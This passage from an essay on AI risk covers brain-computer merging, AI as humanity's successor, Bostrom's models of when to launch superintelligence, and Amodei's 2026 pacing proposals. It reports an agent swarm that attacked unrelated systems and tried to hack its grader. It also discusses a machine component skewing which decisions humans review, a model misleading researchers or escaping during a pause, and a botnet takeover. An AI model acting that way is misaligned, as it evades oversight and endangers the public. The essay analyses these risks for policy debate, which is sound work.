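Kurzweil himself raises a problem that would remain even if brain-computer interfaces arrived in time and worked perfectly. He says the machine part of a merged mind will grow exponentially "while our biological intelligence will stay the same", and he asks where the human decision-making will be once most of a person's thinking happens outside the brain.

In a simple model, a human brain's thinking power stays fixed at 1, while an attached machine part starts at 1 and doubles in power every year. After *t* years the machine part has a power of 2^*t*, so the brain's share of the total falls to 1/(1 + 2^*t*).

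| Years after the two are equal | Machine part (brain = 1) | Brain's share of the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

Starting with a weaker machine part would make little difference. If it had a hundredth of the brain's power, it would match the brain in under seven years and then follow the same path. The bottom row is also equivalent to Kurzweil's own forecast that intelligence will grow a millionfold, since the original brain would then supply about a millionth of the total.

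However, the brain could do a small share of the thinking and still be in control, just as the head of a company does a tiny part of its work and can still run it. Musk's picture of the limbic system relies on the same point. It therefore makes more sense to count decisions. Suppose the brain can weigh 100 choices a day, and the machine part starts at the same rate and doubles every year. After ten years the machine part makes 102,400 choices a day, and the brain can check fewer than one in a thousand of them.

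The brain could still check the hundred decisions that matter most, but only the machine part is quick enough to pick them out and describe them. The human stays in charge in a meaningful sense if the machine part picks fairly and describes the decisions truthfully. Otherwise, the machine part determines what the human approves. Human control therefore depends on whether the machine part is honest and has the right aims, which is the problem merging was supposed to avoid.

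The limbic system is a less reassuring model than Musk hopes. The cortex evolved in the same body as the rest of the brain and dies with it, so both have always depended on that body's survival. Even so, the cortex sometimes overrides the older parts, as when people diet or take vows of celibacy. An AI running in a data centre would not die with the brains connected to it.

The weaker partner in a team of human and machine tends to become a hindrance, as happened in chess. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a program could beat a program playing alone. The programs kept improving, and today a human who overrules one usually makes the move worse. Buterin's plan to involve people in every decision would face the same pressure, because a company that let its AI act alone would beat one that waited for human approval, unless a rule or an agreement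 made both wait.

### Why a faster connection would not fix bad aims

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed several reasons to doubt that brain implants would matter much. Surgery can cause infections, bleeding and lasting damage, and healthy people can get most of the benefit from a screen and a keyboard without it. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, so the limit is the brain's ability to make sense of information, and raising it would mean upgrading nearly the whole brain. Anyone who could build a machine to do all that would have built a human-level AI, which could run just as well outside the skull. Each brain also stores ideas in its own way, so two brains, or a brain and a computer, can't exchange them directly.

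Some of these objections look weaker after twelve years. Decoders can now read individual brains despite their differences, and the Davis patient has used his implant every day for two years. But the decoders read the brain's instructions for moving a hand or forming a word, which are much simpler than a belief or a plan. Sam Kean, who wrote the American Scholar review, doubts that human and machine thinking would fit together at all. He cites Kurzweil's own book, which describes how IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 even though its second and third guesses were often absurd. Kurzweil concluded that its way of thinking was "quite alien to our own". Kean wonders whether a brain wired to something like that would produce an incoherent jumble.

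Musk can reply to Bostrom that his concern is output, which is far slower than input, but output may be slow because thinking is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits a second when typing, talking or playing video games. They predicted that Musk's own brain would communicate with a computer at about that speed, and suggested that he use a telephone. The Neuralink record fits their estimate rather well. It is slightly faster than the typical mouse user's speed, as one would expect if the implant removed the delay of moving a hand but didn't speed up thinking.

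A more basic problem than whether the connection would work is that it would only carry messages, without changing the AI's goals. If the AI were misaligned, the connection would probably make things worse. Kurzweil said in Barcelona that people with a cloud connection won't know whether an answer came from their own brain or from the AI, which he meant as a selling point. A misaligned AI's victim would therefore experience its suggestions as his own ideas and have no reason to be suspicious of them.

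Defenders of merging have better replies than the argument about bandwidth. One is that direct access to the brain could provide an AI with information about what people really want, which today's systems must infer from what people type and click. This might help with misunderstandings, but it wouldn't by itself give the AI the same goals as those people, and the same information could be used to manipulate them.

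A stronger reply uses an idea Bostrom called augmentation. Developers don't know how to give a machine human values, but a human already has them. So developers could gradually make a decent person more intelligent, instead of building a superintelligence from scratch and hoping it turns out kind. Bostrom thought this worth considering, but warned that the person's values might change along the way.

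Augmentation supports merging by improving the brain itself or running a copy of it on a computer, which are the most distant steps on Buterin's path. It doesn't support adding Musk's third layer or Kurzweil's cloud neurons, because those would be artificial systems that developers had trained separately and could have bad aims from the beginning.

Even perfect augmentation would protect only the people who received it. Everyone else would face people with superhuman abilities who might mean them harm. A dictator with a millionfold boost in intelligence would be no safer than a rogue machine. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of merging, concedes that these methods "enhance our intelligence regardless of our values", which is why he wants many people to share them. He ultimately advises people not to rely on "the unstable distinction between humans and AI" and to concentrate on making AI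 safe and aligned with human wellbeing, so he agrees that misalignment has to be solved even if people merge with AI.

### AI as humanity's heir

If the brain supplies a millionth of a merged mind, its death might go unnoticed. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stayed awake and noticed no change. At the end, the skull was empty and the mind continued in a machine. Moravec also argued that robots would be humanity's descendants even if they had never been human. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

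The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, has become the best-known living defender of this view. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* he urged people to prepare for the handover and not to fear it. He gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No single authority speaks for humanity or can decide for everyone.
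2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented people. The first three steps of his reasoning restate the argument that nobody can stop AI forever, but that argument doesn't rule out delaying it.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, holds a similar view, according to other people's accounts. The physicist Max Tegmark described in *Life 3.0* (2017) how Page argued with Musk at a party. Page maintained that digital life was the natural next step in the evolution of the universe and would almost certainly turn out well if people left it free. When Musk worried about humanity, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species for no good reason. Some e/acc supporters agree with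 Page, and Verdon comes close to their view because he accepts purely artificial life.

The moral case for accepting AI as a successor is respectable, though it's easy to make the idea sound monstrous. Most people now think it wrong to value someone less because of race or sex, and many extend this to animals that can suffer. If the ability to think and feel is what matters, it shouldn't matter whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. Machines that could feel might have richer lives than people do, and far more of them could exist, including on planets where humans couldn't breathe. Humanity will also change whatever happens. Nobody alive today will be here in two hundred years, and most people don't regard that as a catastrophe as long as someone worthwhile comes after them. Sutton says people can choose whether to view AIs with horror or with a parent's pride.

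The comparison with parents and children leaves out that parents usually die of old age and would object if their children hastened their deaths. An AI takeover might kill or dispossess eight billion people who hadn't agreed to it, and for them the quality of the beings who replaced them wouldn't make up for that. Sutton told Patel that he prefers changes people accept voluntarily to changes imposed on them. By that standard, most of the takeovers people fear would be wrong, though Moravec's gentle retirement might not be.

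The case for accepting AI as a successor also depends on the successors being worth having, and nobody knows how to check that. They might feel nothing. Bostrom imagined a future full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and compared it to "a Disneyland without children". Successors might also be conscious but cruel, or care only about something pointless. Page is confident that free digital minds will turn out well, but that depends on what they will want, and he has no more evidence about that than anyone else. Developers would have to influence what a successor cares about to make it a good one, and they don't yet know how to do that reliably.

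Accepting AI as a successor does not lower the risk of human extinction. If Page persuaded Buterin to accept it, AI would be just as likely to wipe people out, but Buterin would no longer count some of those outcomes as catastrophes. Only his values would have changed, which would not reassure anyone who doesn't share them.

Accepting AI as humanity's successor isn't a good argument for building it quickly. In a race, the successor would be whichever system somebody finished first. If humanity is going to have only one successor, and it may run things for billions of years, a few extra decades spent developing it would be a very short delay by comparison.

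## The argument that delay costs more lives than it saves

A delay of a few decades is short for a civilisation, but many people alive today won't live that long, and some of them may die of diseases that AI would have cured if it had been developed sooner.

Max More made this point in the essay the Extropy Institute published in 2000. He told Bill Joy that he too worried about human extinction and saw it happening every day, "one by one". He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people hardly notice unless it affects someone close to them. He predicted that later generations would wonder why crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never demonstrated for faster research into ageing.

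In 2004 More turned this thinking into a general rule, the Proactionary Principle. He offered it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, under which regulators should guard against a serious harm even when scientists aren't certain of it. More wanted anyone considering a restriction to count the benefits it would prevent, to rely on science rather than popular fears, and to make the restriction proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm. The principle doesn't always favour going ahead, because if AI has a real chance of killing everyone, a proportionate restriction might be severe.

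Marc Andreessen's claim that deaths from slower AI are "a form of murder" avoids this problem only because he puts the chance of catastrophe at zero. Nick Bostrom thinks the chance is substantial and has tried to work out how much risk people should accept.

### Bostrom's simple model

Bostrom states the argument most precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026. He was replying partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. One could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", he wrote, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Other critics had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient today, but without it the patient will die anyway, probably within months.

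His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a friendly superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

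(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a 90% risk of extinction, for example, people could still expect 140 years on average.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Before superintelligence, a person's yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ (1/40) and the quality of a year of life is *q*₀. Afterwards, these become *m*₁ (1/1,400) and *q*₁. If life became both longer and twice as good, the limit would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra length already accounts for nearly all the gain.

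The length of life itself matters much more. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Every optimist who has estimated the risk has put it lower than that, so all of them could prefer launching now to never launching without believing in thousand-year lives.

### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence. The usual proposal is to build it later, after more safety research, so Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk starts at *p*₀, it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, where *r* measures the speed of safety progress (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). Life expectancy with a launch in year *t* is then

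*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance of surviving it and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If research reduces the risk of extinction by 10% a year, the break-even risk is about 19%. At that level, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would otherwise have survived the launch.

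| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk is soon low, and when it is very slow, because waiting gains little. If research made no progress at all, an immediate launch would be best under the model even at a 95% risk, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 70 years on average. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Vitalik Buterin's estimate of 12% would mean launching at once, and Dario Amodei's 25% would mean waiting about three years.

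These waits depend heavily on a simplification. Bostrom assumes everyone has the same 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or only 0.8% of the world's population. People have 40 years left on average because most will die in old age and very few in the next year or two. A short wait would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as he assumes.

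At a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. Someone who starts from a 20% risk would wait about eleven years instead of eight months. Buterin's estimate would justify waiting about six years, and Amodei's about thirteen. Bostrom could reply that the death rate should include the danger of a world war or an engineered plague, but these would have to kill well over 100 million people a year on average to make up the difference.

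In one version of the paper, Bostrom wrote that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the version he posted online for discussion, he called this "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

### Discounting and the value of extra years

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several steps. The table shows the results for three starting points at each step, and each row includes the changes from the rows above.

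| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| People value each later year 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra years lose value as life gets longer | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

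Discounting favours patience because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future and so count for little now, while dying in a failed launch is still as great a loss. A better life after the launch favours haste, but only up to a point. Making that life 10,000 times better would hardly change the best time to launch, because the main concern is already to be alive when that life starts.

The last row takes into account that ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He takes the strength of this effect from health economics studies, and it is fairly mild. It would lower the acceptable risk in his first model only from 97% to about 93%.

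In these models, launching at the best time is still very dangerous. With all the refinements included, if the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 20.6%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, that chance is 47.9%.

The average also hides a conflict between the old and the young. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so until she starts to age, she loses almost nothing by waiting. With 10% progress a year, someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would do best to launch at any risk below 48%. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary, points out that Western politicians tend to be old, which gives them an extra reason to hurry.

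Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst-off would also favour an earlier launch, because poor or sick people have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers the objection that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and that the young deserve their turn. He suspects that this feeling comes from the miseries of old age, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. Even with those miseries, people want to live. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

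### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, every year of safety research is equally useful. Bostrom expects the research to be most useful just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. Researchers could then study that system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use its help.

In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. The rate then jumps to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for another year, before dropping to 5% and finally 2%. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause before release is about nine months. At 50% it is 1.3 years, and at 80% it is 2.2 years.

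Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could choose how quickly to reach that point. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario with a 50% risk, he concludes that they should skip the five years, build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

The advice depends on the speeds of progress he put into the model, which nobody has measured. His reason for expecting a burst of progress is sensible, but the system that researchers are studying may be clever enough to mislead them. The model also counts the risk of catastrophe only at launch. If the system could escape from the laboratory during the pause, building it quickly would itself be dangerous.

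Bostrom's last model adds safety tests. Nobody knows the true risk at first, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, where the system already exists, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because people can launch the system once it has passed enough of them. A fixed pause can't adjust to test results, so even people who want to launch quickly have a good reason to support mandatory testing.

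### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. The main ones are these:

- **Bad timing:** a pause that comes too early looks pointless afterwards, so people refuse the next one.
- **Displacement:** the work moves to secret programmes, less careful countries or the armed forces, which the law may exempt.
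- **A sudden leap:** chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI jumps ahead when the pause ends, and people have had no practice with the systems in between.
- **Lasting controls:** a government strong enough to enforce the pause becomes more totalitarian.
- **No end date:** a short pause turns into a permanent ban, because each year there is a reason to wait one more. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.
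- **Backlash:** the campaign radicalises some of its supporters, or AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.

He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, and in his five-year scenario the best pause is that short only if the risk is fairly low. For longer pauses, he suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check, though rivals might not keep such a deal.

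A critic objected that most of this list describes pauses that fail, so it doesn't count against a pause that succeeds. That is fair for secret programmes and badly timed pauses, but less so for totalitarian controls and permanent bans, which are more likely if a pause is enforced very well.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) passed on the abstract to readers, which omits this disclaimer but includes the claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

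### Existing people and future people

Bostrom uses a person-affecting view in all his models, meaning that outcomes matter only for their effects on people who already exist. On this view, extinction is about as bad as eight billion early deaths. It is far worse on an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later. More's "serial extinction" fits the person-affecting view, but when people die one by one, others remain to continue the species.

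Bostrom used to be known for the impersonal view. In a 2003 paper he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. He planned to include an impersonal analysis in the new paper, but left it for later work that he said "might never get done".

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. On this view, delay does harm only if humanity might not survive it or might lose part of its future. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes that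 delay lowers the total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined, and may raise it otherwise.

The same formula can represent both views, which differ in how much is lost with each year of waiting. The table starts from a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The last two rows use invented background risks and assume that a successful superintelligence would remove them.

| What a year of waiting costs | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
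|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of existing people die (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.8% of existing people die (today's death rate) | 6% | 11 years |
| A 1% chance that something else ends humanity | 9% | 8 years |
| A 0.1% chance that something else ends humanity | 1% | 29 years |

The impersonal view usually favours a longer wait, but it can favour a shorter one. Someone who holds it and thinks nuclear war or engineered plagues have a 1% chance of ending humanity every year should wait about eight years, less than the eleven that today's death rate would justify for someone who cares only about the living.

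People can care about both their own survival and future generations, and even a modest concern for future generations is enough to overturn the case for a quick launch. After Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The optimal wait rose from eight months to eleven years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Those people would still expect to live 1,008 years.

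### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, accepts that Bostrom openly left out future generations, but calls the passage saying so a "deniability clause". He expects Bostrom to disown any reckless policy as merely the result of a calculation. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first when there may not be time for the rest.

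Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He thinks that ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and says that Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

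Supporters of faster AI development can reply that a ban also imposes deaths on people without their consent, from diseases that AI might have cured. But unlike extinction, a ban can be reversed if people change their minds.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the related objection on LessWrong that existing people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that people who love their children may want to wait, but people who love their elderly parents may want to hurry, so the two roughly cancel out. He thought AI might help people understand the world, and he said the wish for the world to go on belonged in the impersonal analysis he had put off.

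That last answer is weak, because the people who want humanity to continue are alive now. A grandmother who wants it to continue after her death loses something she cares about if it doesn't, even if we give no weight to the unborn.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called it "deeply sociopathic" to make public decisions with no concern for anyone but the living. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about all possible future people. Another commenter supported him, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did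 not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

Both sides have a point. Most people care much less about distant generations than about their own families, but they still care somewhat, and in the rerun of the model even a little concern changes the result considerably.

The most uncomfortable objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom says his risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. The simple model therefore scores a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the plan monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse, since the plan guarantees survivors. Bostrom answered that the model measures life expectancy and doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that choosing people to kill may be wrong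 in a way that letting technology advance is not.

Commenters also argued over a milder version of Andreessen's murder charge. One held that a delayed cure is a benefit people miss rather than a harm someone does to them, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before a discovery. Another replied that a government that forbids the research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. That reply works if the operation endangers only the patient, but stopping the surgeon may be right if the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital.

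Other critics pointed out that a launch has more than two possible results. If only a few thousand billionaires lived longer, average life expectancy would barely rise above 40 years. AI could also leave people alive in permanent servitude to whoever controls it, which many would consider worse than death. Bostrom's models include neither outcome, and adding them would lower the risk that people should accept.

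### Longer lives or greater wealth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer, and the economist Charles Jones has studied how much danger that would justify. As Bostrom summarises it, Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction in any year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, which economists also use to measure how much people dislike risk.

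Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. Suppose too that people initially value a year of life at six times their yearly income. Another year of AI trades a 1% chance of losing everything for 10% more income, which is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly income. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they eventually reach that threshold and should stop.

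| What each doubling of income adds to wellbeing | How long to run AI | Income at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before | 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 years | 1.6 times higher | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 years | 1.3 times higher | 2% |

Extra money buys less and less happiness, so people who dislike risk even moderately should accept very little of it for the sake of wealth. Jones found that they should accept much more if AI also lowers death rates, because they are then weighing one risk of death against another. More's argument about ageing is therefore a better reason to take chances with AI than Andreessen's argument about growth.

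The argument against delay would be much weaker if people could live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, five years away, that slows ageing by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for safe AI at about the same risk to their own lives as waiting less than ten years today. If the system already exists and the initial risk is 50%, cutting the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause becomes 14.9 years.

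One LessWrong critic complained that Bostrom had modelled safety research in great detail but never estimated how likely a life-extending treatment was. Others brought up cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that future medicine can revive them. More has spent much of his career in this field. If cryonics works, people who die during a delay may not be lost for good. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity research or cryonics would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that the research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. If people could become safe both individually and collectively, he wrote, even the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace".

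## Optimists who now favour slowing the most advanced AI

Dario Amodei has personal reasons to care about the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He mentioned both at the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay in which he asked AI companies, including his own, to slow down.

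He still believed in AI's benefits, but he had come to think that people were more likely to get them if the companies building the strongest models slowed down a little. Within nine hours, the heads of his main rivals had publicly agreed.

### Amodei's earlier position

Amodei's best-known account of AI's benefits is his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center" that would fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. In January 2026 he published a companion essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which covered misalignment, misuse, concentrated power, lost jobs and unforeseen risks.

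Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's paper on timing, read the companion essay as accelerationist too. He complained that Amodei insisted on pushing ahead with AI's capabilities, caricatured the people he called "doomers", and ended with the words "We have no time to lose." Although the essay is about danger, the label is fair as far as speed is concerned. The law Amodei wanted to start with would have made companies disclose their safety practices, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, but disclosure alone does not slow development.

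Amodei's position shifted during the year. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that by June, Anthropic wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

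### What changed his mind

In September Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that this process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Anthropic's engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

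Amodei's second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Amodei called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". They did little damage, but he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

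Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense". Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are worth studying and that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause also rests on the idea that a pause is more useful once models are advanced enough to study. Supporters of the 2023 pause can reply that governments could have used the time to prepare laws and inspections, which don't depend on studying advanced models.

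In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, which is outside evidence for the first of Amodei's reasons. METR drew on the company's internal data and concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported the finding alongside Amodei's next proposals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so others can't fully check the estimate, and progress on messier tasks may be slower. If the estimate is right, though, Anthropic could halve its speed without stagnating, because its models would still be improving as fast as they did in 2024 and 2025.

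### The measures

The September essay set out a three-step plan in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of development, and the United States would seek a deal with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible deals by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared that limit to the Cold War treaties that capped each side's missiles but left both able to deter an attack.

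*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed on 30 November, with an outline for American legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts:

1. **Risk assessments:** companies would assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
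2. **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts would work inside each company with the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in some banks.
4. **A speed limit:** companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
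5. **Pacing:** once a model crossed a set level of capability, its developer could not continue training or release it without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth and newest measure is a waiting period. Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen considerably. During that time the company could not use the new model to make future models more capable, but could continue that research with its older models. This differs from the short wait on the ladder of restriction because it limits the company's own use of the model and need not keep the model from customers.

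Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, sees great benefits in the technology, and thinks it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does want companies to slow down before there is an emergency, whereas Buterin would save his soft pause for one.

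Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily, as an experiment. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and it has put off training its next model from November until at least January. Parekh reports that the company is also moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

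### How much time the wait would buy

Häggström had compared Anthropic to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he should stop the car. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He reasoned that if the point of no return is six model generations away, six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days.

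Even that may be too generous, since he assumed for the sake of argument that all progress would stop during each wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting group's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In this model, the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because a company's older models are only slightly worse than its newest, so research hardly slows. The result depends on the model's accuracy, but the mechanism is plausible, and the delay is well short of Amodei's extra year or two.

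He accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months at most. A delay of 126 days fits within that lead, but a two-year delay would need China's agreement.

A short delay, at least, is easy to defend against the argument that people would die whom superintelligence could have saved. At today's death rate, about 21 million people, or roughly 0.25% of humanity, die in 126 days. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, the delay would be worth it for people alive today if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.25 percentage points. The next table uses the method from Bostrom's basic model and treats each starting figure as a risk of extinction, although Amodei's 25% covered other disasters too.

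| Risk now | Yearly fall in risk | Fall over 126 days | Worth the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Amodei) | 10% | 0.9 points | Yes |
| 12% (Buterin) | 10% | 0.4 points | Yes |
| 25% (Amodei) | 1% | 0.1 points | No |

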